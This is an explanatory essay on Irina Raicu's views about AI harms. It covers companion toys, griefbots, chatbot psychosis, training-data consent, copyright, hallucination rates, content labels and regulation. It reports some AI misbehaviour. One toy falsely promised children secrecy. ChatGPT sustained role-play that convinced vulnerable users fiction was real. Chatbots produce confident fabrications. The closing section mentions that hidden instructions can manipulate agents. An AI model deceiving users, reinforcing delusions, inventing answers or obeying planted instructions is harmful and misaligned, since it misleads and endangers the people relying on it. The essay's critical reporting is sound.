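Mitchem liked the advice because it seemed to be based on objective data rather than human emotions. Raicu described it as what "the collective hive mind on the internet would say", which is more accurate, since the data are largely what other people have written. She disliked the idea that there is a right way to communicate, because the right words depend on who is talking and the context. "There is no formula for a lot of this stuff," she says in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *How AI Chatbots are Helping Some People Have Hard Conversations*. She also feared that people would begin to wonder whom they were really talking to.

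That fear applies much more to a love letter written by ChatGPT than to these fathers, who each talked with their own child in person. Mitchem's case is more relevant to the results of Zhao and colleagues. He used to take such questions to a book or to his weekly men's support group. The conversation with his son went better, but he may have talked to the group less.

### Talking dolls and AI toys

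Raicu considers the effect of AI on children the most urgent of the problems she discussed with The Deep View. She mentioned lawsuits against the companion app Character.AI by parents whose children had harmed themselves. Axios reports that in January 2026 the company settled several suits from families whose children had died by suicide or been injured. Raicu also worried about the many children whose attachment to a chatbot will never lead to a lawsuit but may change what they expect from people.

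Her interest in the subject goes back to Hello Barbie, a talking doll she wrote about in 2015. A child pressed the doll's belt buckle and spoke, Barbie answered, and the recording went to the cloud and then to a parent's phone. Raicu asked people who had talked to their dolls how they would have felt if their parents had listened. The idea astonished them, because the whole point of talking to a doll had been to try out things they would never have said to anybody else. Critics called Hello Barbie's responses sexist, hackers broke into it, and it eventually disappeared from shops after selling poorly.

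Hello Barbie's main fault was that it let adults listen. The toys in Raicu's December 2025 post, *Bunnies that Switch Voices, Sunflowers that Claim to Be Cacti*, have a further problem, because nobody fully controls their answers. Raicu draws on tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which found that an AI teddy bear would discuss subjects unsuitable for children. PIRG's researchers pointed out that companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12 but build them largely on the same technology as adult chatbots, whose developers don't recommend them for children. The bear's maker withdrew it and put it back on sale a week later, after what it called a rigorous review.

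PIRG also found no fine print explaining what data the bear's maker collects. In separate tests by NBC News, one plush toy lowered its voice and insisted that Taiwan was part of China. At least one toy promised testers that it wouldn't tell anyone what they said, although the company's policy allowed it to share conversations with other companies. A child who believes that promise is worse off than a child with a Hello Barbie, because the promise encourages the child to confide in the toy.

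*AI Toys* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews media for families, assessed three other toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. The testers judged 27% of the outputs unsuitable for children, including content about self-harm and drugs. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. Common Sense Media concludes that the real rate is much higher than parents think, but the two figures are not comparable. The testers counted outputs, while the survey counted parents, and the testers asked some questions just to see how the toys would respond. Parents may well miss things, since a third were unsure, but a child playing normally is unlikely to hear something unsuitable in a quarter of a toy's replies.

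The assessment comes closest to Raicu's central concern when it warns that an always agreeable toy can make real relationships seem difficult. This is a judgment about child development that adults testing three toys could not confirm. The testers did establish that the companies designed the toys to remember conversations, use the child's name and present themselves as friends, though only 22% of parents want a toy to be a companion. Some companies limit free use to 30 hours a month, so a child's attachment to the toy becomes a reason to subscribe.

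### Griefbots

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates a dead person using their messages, recordings or other traces. Raicu told The Deep View that it is "a kind of digital taxidermy". You would be horrified if someone offered to stuff your dead mother and make her mouth move while she repeated the sort of thing she used to say. Raicu thinks griefbots don't provoke the same horror only because they have no body. A mourner can't have a relationship with a griefbot by exchanging messages with it, because there is no other person there.

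She objected to chatbot copies of people well before ChatGPT. She told McHugh (2018), in *Our Bots, Ourselves*, that such a copy would be "a stagnant version of you" or, if it could learn, would change in ways you would not have chosen. Either way, it would no longer match the person it is meant to represent. She added a moral objection in an interview with The Guardian. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Grief in the age of AI*, she says that people keep "dignitary rights" after death that extend to their voices and images, and that a griefbot treats the dead as a means to an end.

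Another statement often associated with Raicu is less certainly hers. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *After You Die, You Could Be Resurrected as a Chatbot* credits her with a passage from Popular Mechanics that calls a chatbot of a dead person "already a violation of a deceased person's autonomy". The opening of Linder's (2022) magazine article of the same title discusses a Microsoft patent for chatbots based on specific people and quotes Raicu on a different point, that one could "put words into people's mouths that they never said". The autonomy passage could be Linder's own prose, so the Center's attribution is weak evidence of Raicu's wording. The passage is consistent with her views, since she told The Deep View that consent is "really important".

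Even if the dead person had consented, she told Krietzberg, the seller's motives would still trouble her. A griefbot might help for a month after a death, but no business designs one to tell the mourner when to stop using it. The business wants to keep the customer and raise the price, and a widow who talks to her husband's imitation for years may have less chance of meeting anyone new. A company could address much of this by selling griefbots that expire. But according to *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?*, many mourners use cheaper companion apps instead of going to specialist companies, and the makers of those apps have no reason to treat the conversation as temporary.

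Raicu feels "a lot of compassion" for mourners who use griefbots, and says people grieve so differently that she would not judge what anyone does in the first time of need. When Krietzberg mentioned users who said a griefbot had given them closure, Raicu did not dispute it, and their claim is compatible with her distinction between a month and a period of years.

### Chatbot psychosis

"Chatbot psychosis" is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for cases in which people develop delusions or sink deeper into them during long exchanges with a chatbot that goes along with what they say. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, posted on 31 October 2025, Raicu quotes the journalist Kashmir Hill, who found that ChatGPT could enter a fictional role-play lasting days or weeks and convince vulnerable users that the fiction was true.

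Until then the evidence had been mostly individual cases. In August 2025, a review of chatbot harms in Psychiatric Times (2025) described itself as "necessarily anecdotal", because nobody was monitoring them systematically. Then on 27 October OpenAI published an estimate. About 0.07% of the users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Raicu sets this beside Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users, and the multiplication is simple:

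0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000 people a week.

This figure counts people whose messages showed possible signs, not people whom ChatGPT made ill. Among 800 million people, many would have been psychotic or manic anyway. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 healthy users, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false positives. But the method will also miss people whose delusions don't show in what they type, and the total over a year could be considerably higher because different people may have a crisis in different weeks. The figure does show that OpenAI knew even a very rare problem involves a great many people at this scale.

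Raicu also quotes Steven Adler, who led safety research projects at OpenAI until late 2024. Adler wants companies to disclose more, but warns that what they choose to release will tend to make them look good. Raicu follows his warning directly with OpenAI's claim that it had reduced responses falling short of its desired behavior by 65–80%. The claim was the subtitle of the post in which OpenAI released a less flattering figure, half a million people in possible crisis. Readers can't judge the reduction without knowing the starting point. If 10% of the relevant responses fell short before, between 2% and 3.5% still do; if half did, between 10% and 17.5% still do.

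## What does she ask of companies about data, errors and labels?

Raicu mostly asks AI companies for disclosure. She wants people to know what happens to the things they post, what chatbots get wrong and how the technology harms the environment, early enough to act on it. On training data, she thinks people should also have a choice.

### Posts that became training data

In the podcast, Raicu imagined a time traveler going back about 15 years to warn students joining Facebook, journalists joining Twitter, families uploading photographs to Flickr and children using Musical.ly, the precursor of TikTok. The traveler tells them that companies will one day collect everything they posted, even the comments they left for their grandmothers, break it into tokens and mash those together into new text, images and video. They would have thought it was science fiction, she told The Deep View, because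 nobody had designed the platforms or posted on them with that use in mind.

The example helps explain why she separates this problem from tracking. People who disliked tracking could at least guess what they were agreeing to, since advertisers had always wanted to know about their customers. Hardly anyone in 2010 could have given meaningful consent to having their writing used to train a chatbot. Platforms argue that their terms of service allow it, but terms broad enough to cover a use nobody foresaw would cover almost anything. Other companies scraped the open web and had no agreement with the writers.

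Raicu had made a similar point about pictures by early February 2023. Lensa AI, an app that turned selfies into stylized portraits, used an image model trained on pictures from the web. In a comment to Lifewire, quoted in Laptop Mag's *This popular photo app can exploit your selfies however it wants*, she said the people who uploaded those pictures never "intended that their photos be processed in this way". She added that users' selfies would further refine the model. That was less certain, because the terms of use allowed almost anything but, according to the privacy policy, the company used the photos only to apply filters and effects. This contradiction supports her proposal in Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Your Favorite Photo app Could put Your Privacy at Risk* that society should hold app-makers accountable for how they acquire data and for what their privacy policies promise,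 instead of asking users to protect themselves.

She asks whether people on social media understand what happens to their posts, whether they have a choice, and whether they can change their minds later. She said people often change their minds once they have an illness to keep from an employer or more people to protect. She does not tell people to stay off social media, since their needs differ.

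Generative AI does worst at letting people change their minds about sharing their data. The notes to The Deep View's episode link to a guide to stopping X from training its AI on users' posts, but a setting like that mainly affects future training. Deleting a post from a dataset does not undo the changes that training on it has already made to a model. Raicu also wants more discussion of expiration dates for data. European privacy law limits the use of data to a stated purpose, but she doubts anyone will care about that purpose in a hundred years. She recalled the European bureaucrats who kept very good lists of who was Jewish, without intending the use the Nazis made of them.

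In April 2024, Raicu commented on a wearable AI microphone whose "consent mode" for recording new voices was reportedly off unless the owner turned it on. She called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy", according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, and said privacy needs to be the default. If the same standard applied to training data, platforms would have to ask users first, and an opt-out buried in a settings menu would not be enough.

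### Pay, replacement and copyright

Raicu describes two further complaints from artists, that companies took their work without paying and that the resulting products may replace them. Payment would address only the first, because an illustrator who gets a few dollars for her portfolio can still lose clients to a model trained on it.

An art form can survive AI even if many of its artists lose their income. In late 2024 Raicu found most AI art "pretty crappy", and she expected people to keep wanting work by other people, just as they still go to the theater although there are movies. But she concedes that plenty of people are happy with clichés, citing Hallmark movies, and a client who needs a stock picture for a brochure doesn't need it to be moving. Not all artists object to the tools. One of Raicu's colleagues in engineering, who trained in opera, uses AI to help her compose and to accompany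 herself.

Castro (2023), in *Critics of Generative AI Are Worrying About the Wrong IP Issues*, rejects demands for both permission and payment. He sees no reason to hold AI to a higher standard than young painters, who study pictures in galleries without asking the artists or paying the museum extra. He also argues that any one person's contribution is tiny. By his estimate, Thomas Kinkade, the most common artist in a sample of Stable Diffusion's training images, accounted for 0.0015% of the total.

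That figure divides a count from one set of images by the size of another. The 9,268 Kinkade pictures came from a sample of 12 million, but Castro divided by the full 600 million:

9,268 ÷ 600,000,000 = 0.0015%, whereas 9,268 ÷ 12,000,000 = 0.077%.

His figure is right only if the other 588 million images included no Kinkades. The share is small either way, but it still justifies a small payment. The comparison with students is weaker still, because no student can produce millions of pictures for everyone who might have hired the painter. Castro himself expects AI to substitute for stock images, simple marketing copy and royalty-free music.

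He left the legal question to the courts but saw precedent for them to find most uses of generative AI lawful under fair use, the doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's permission. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco gave that view partial support. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and he suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. Neither ruling binds other courts. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case over the pirated books.

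Raicu's ethical claim does not depend on how such cases end. Fair use determines whether a company needs permission from the copyright owner, who is often not the person with reason to object. Someone in a photograph usually doesn't own the copyright. A publisher may hold the right to license a novel for training without asking the novelist. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of a book and trains on it owes the author nothing more. In all these situations, the company may have acted lawfully without giving the people concerned an explanation or a choice.

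### Credible-sounding falsehoods

Raicu was worried about fabricated output within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In The Daily Beast's *A Chatbot Could Never Write This Article. Here’s Why*, published on 16 January 2023, she warned people who were using ChatGPT to look things up that it could generate "completely credible-, accurate-sounding bullshit". Its polish makes fabrications harder to catch, because readers often recognise a bad source by its clumsy prose or odd details. She wanted journalists to avoid overhyping the tools and to explain them in terms that non-technologists can understand.

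In March 2026 she was more concerned about users. O'Loughlin paraphrases her as saying that companies promise safeguards against errors, but people who cede all their critical thinking to AI risk falling for artificial memories and a reimagined past. Better models do not remove this risk and could make it worse, because few people keep checking a source that is wrong only once in two hundred answers.

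The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one part of the problem with its "hallucination rate". This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. Leading models differ widely. The firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at maximum effort, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

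A model can have a high rate even if most of its answers are true. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, answers six wrongly and declines four. Its rate is 60%, because it gave false answers to six of the ten questions it didn't get right. Another gets 40 right, answers 12 wrongly and declines 48, for a rate of 20%. The second model is more likely to decline when it doesn't have the right answer, but it gives twice as many false answers. Someone choosing a chatbot needs to know both the rate and how often the model answers correctly.

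The wide range suggests that developers partly control how often their models guess, which bears on Raicu's question about whether false certainty is a design flaw. If one company can make guessing rare, its competitors will find it hard to call guessing an unavoidable property of language models. They could reply that a cautious model sometimes declines to answer questions it would have got right, and that customers prefer answers.

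### Labels

False material made on purpose is a different problem. Raicu said in September 2023 that generative AI makes "the fake stuff more believable, easier to generate, faster" (Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, *How Generative AI Could Influence the 2024 US Presidential Race*). Governments and platforms have mostly responded with labels and with watermarks, signals embedded in content to identify it as AI-made.

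Raicu has made one clear public comment about labels. It came after Meta announced a plan to label AI-generated images on its platforms, which Cawley (2024) reported on 7 February in *Facebook and Instagram Plan to Label All AI-Generated Images*. By April, Techopedia had quoted her as saying that people might rely on watermarks too much. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Big Tech Offers to Watermark AI Content*, she says that people who don't realize watermarks can be removed might believe that "content that’s not watermarked is not AI-generated".

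How bad that inference is depends on who made the picture. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 450 of them. Of the 550 unlabeled pictures, 50 are AI-made, or about 9%, so a viewer who assumes an unlabeled picture is genuine will usually be right. But those 50 will probably include most of the AI-made pictures meant to deceive, because their makers had a reason to remove the mark.

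Since summer 2026, the European Union has required companies to mark AI-generated content and deepfakes on matters of public interest such as politics and health, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank. The rules exempt content that has had genuine human review or editorial control, so readers can't conclude from a missing label that a person wrote an article. The United States has no federal requirement, though several states have acted. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires large providers to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them.

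Labels may also have little effect on people who do see them. Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed more than 1,500 Americans a policy argument written by GPT-4o, on a subject such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The labels changed who people thought had written the argument, but did not significantly change their support for the policy, their judgments of the argument's accuracy or their willingness to share it.

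That is not necessarily a failure, because the quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. The researchers had also corrected factual errors and chosen topics that aren't very divisive, and the word "expert" may have given the AI some authority. Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026), in *Understanding AI transparency*, a research review written to inform the EU rules, report that labels on news and political content tend to make it seem less credible, whatever its quality. They also find that a label that says only "AI-generated" leads people to assume that AI did all the work, even if a person wrote the text and used AI to tidy it. They recommend saying how AI was used, and letting users filter AI-generated content if the aim is to give them control.

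Unlike an argument, a photograph is evidence whose value depends on how it was made. Fortune (2026) reports on a proposed New York City rule that would require disclosure of AI-altered pictures in rental listings. A TikTok user complaining about misleading listings described visiting a Harlem apartment that had appeared to have a loft with a dining area and bedroom, and finding not even a ladder. A label would help a renter decide whether to make the trip. Raicu has also commented on enhanced listing photos, though without mentioning labels. She says in Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *AI-enhanced Photos Show up in Real Estate Listings* that buying a home requires a relationship, "and relationships need trust."

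In *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), ITIF opposes all compulsory labels and asks policymakers to build trust in digital content as a whole. The New York case is a reason to be selective about mandates rather than reject them all. Disclosure makes most sense where people rely on a picture as a record of something real and a regulator can identify who posted it.

### What companies should say about a new model

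Raicu blames many of these problems on the race to release products. "I think we're back to breaking things," she told The Daily Beast in January 2023, alluding to Facebook's old slogan. She later said that big companies fear smaller ones will overtake them, and that "the smaller companies are taking bigger chances", in an extract reproduced by the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. By April 2024 she had also criticized "fauxtomation", in which companies sell a service as automated while people behind the scenes do much of the work. She said it reflected a push to sell things "before they actually work as intended or advertised".

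In her Mercury News opinion article, Raicu argues that the companies are using up public trust, including trust in the government agencies and nonprofits that adopt their flawed tools. But a company that waits until its product works may lose the market to a competitor that releases sooner, while the loss of trust hurts the whole industry. This supports Raicu's conclusion in the podcast, that "the incentives have to change", more than it supports an appeal to each company's conscience.

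Competition also leads companies to disclose less. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its 98-page paper gave no details of the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said competition was the main reason, according to Fortune (2023). Fast Company Middle East's *Critics denounce a lack of transparency around GPT-4’s tech* quotes Raicu's objection that "knowing what's in the data set enables researchers to point out what's missing". If researchers know that a dataset contains little Romanian, for instance, they know where to look for mistakes. They could also check whether GPT-4's training data contained questions from the bar exam on which OpenAI advertised the model's score.

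Outsiders can find some gaps by testing the finished model, but testing rarely shows whose work it was trained on. In the same article, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz suggests the secrecy may have been a legal defense, since Getty Images had just sued another AI company over the pictures it used for training. If so, the secrecy also kept artists from learning whether they had a claim.

Raicu's most practical proposal is that companies publish two or three paragraphs with each model they release, explaining what it is, its limitations and the impact it might have. "And they don't do it," she told The Deep View. OpenAI and Anthropic have done part of this by publishing system cards with their major models, which discuss weaknesses and risks in far more detail than she asked for. But these are long technical documents, and someone asking a chatbot about a rash will not read one first. Her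 proposal is therefore still mostly unmet, though it would cost companies almost nothing.

Newer laws cover other parts of her list. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which would help a researcher looking for broad gaps but not an illustrator looking for her own drawings. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it was not written for ordinary users who need to know that a chatbot invents references. On environmental impact, the EU requires developers to document a model's energy consumption for regulators but not to show it to users.

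### Energy and free tools

The missing energy figures matter to Raicu because so many people first encountered these tools as free toys. She said in the podcast that they are "not free at all", because the company absorbs a cost that users never realize exists. She asked listeners to tell at least five other people about the environmental impact and to avoid wasteful uses, such as turning a document into a podcast with two AI speakers when nobody needs one. She said image and video generators use the most energy.

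Charging for the product would be a poor way to reveal the cost of its electricity or the pollution it causes. The company pays for the electricity, but the neighbors of a gas-powered data center breathe the pollution. A flat monthly subscription hides what one more video adds to either, just as a free account does. Krietzberg's suggestion that each response state its electricity use and emissions would address this more directly, provided the company calculated the figures honestly.

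Beyond the podcast, Raicu was the lead organizer of a daylong public conference on AI and the environment, according to her Climate One profile. One researcher there warned that the small nuclear reactors proposed for data centers were unproven and years away. Raicu is less one-sided in a 2026 blog post on water in California than in her advice to listeners. According to the summary in her blog index, she warns that oversimplification will hurt both opponents and proponents of data centers when information is as scarce as water.

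### State and local rules, and hope

Raicu said the federal government "won't" pass anything and advised people to press their state, county and city governments, which are easier to reach and care more about what constituents say. The labeling laws and New York's proposal fit that advice. But a city that can make a landlord disclose an altered photograph cannot inspect the training data of a company on the other side of the country.

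In April 2024, Raicu responded to a version of companies' complaint that state rules produce a patchwork. She told the San Francisco Chronicle that internet providers had opposed federal regulation and "ended up with a patchwork of laws". AI companies that resist national rules risk the same result.

She also thinks governments buy AI badly. She said officials dealing with teenagers' mental health problems hear pitches for chatbot therapists as a cheap solution, then spend millions before discovering that the product doesn't work. She gave no example, so this is better read as a warning to test before buying than as a finding about such products.

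Near the end of the podcast, Krietzberg asked Raicu whether she was hopeful. "I can't say that I'm hopeful overall," she replied. She was discouraged about cybersecurity because companies still fail at the basics and are now adding AI agents that can be manipulated by instructions hidden in the material they read. She found privacy encouraging, since people had come to accept its importance and governments were slowly passing laws.

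In March 2026, O'Loughlin presented Raicu as hopeful, and her remark that "We can make different choices" supports that. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Krietzberg had asked her to predict how society would cope, while the later remark is about what people are able to do. She had also already urged the podcast's listeners to use their power as citizens. And she still told O'Loughlin that human relationships "are definitely at risk."
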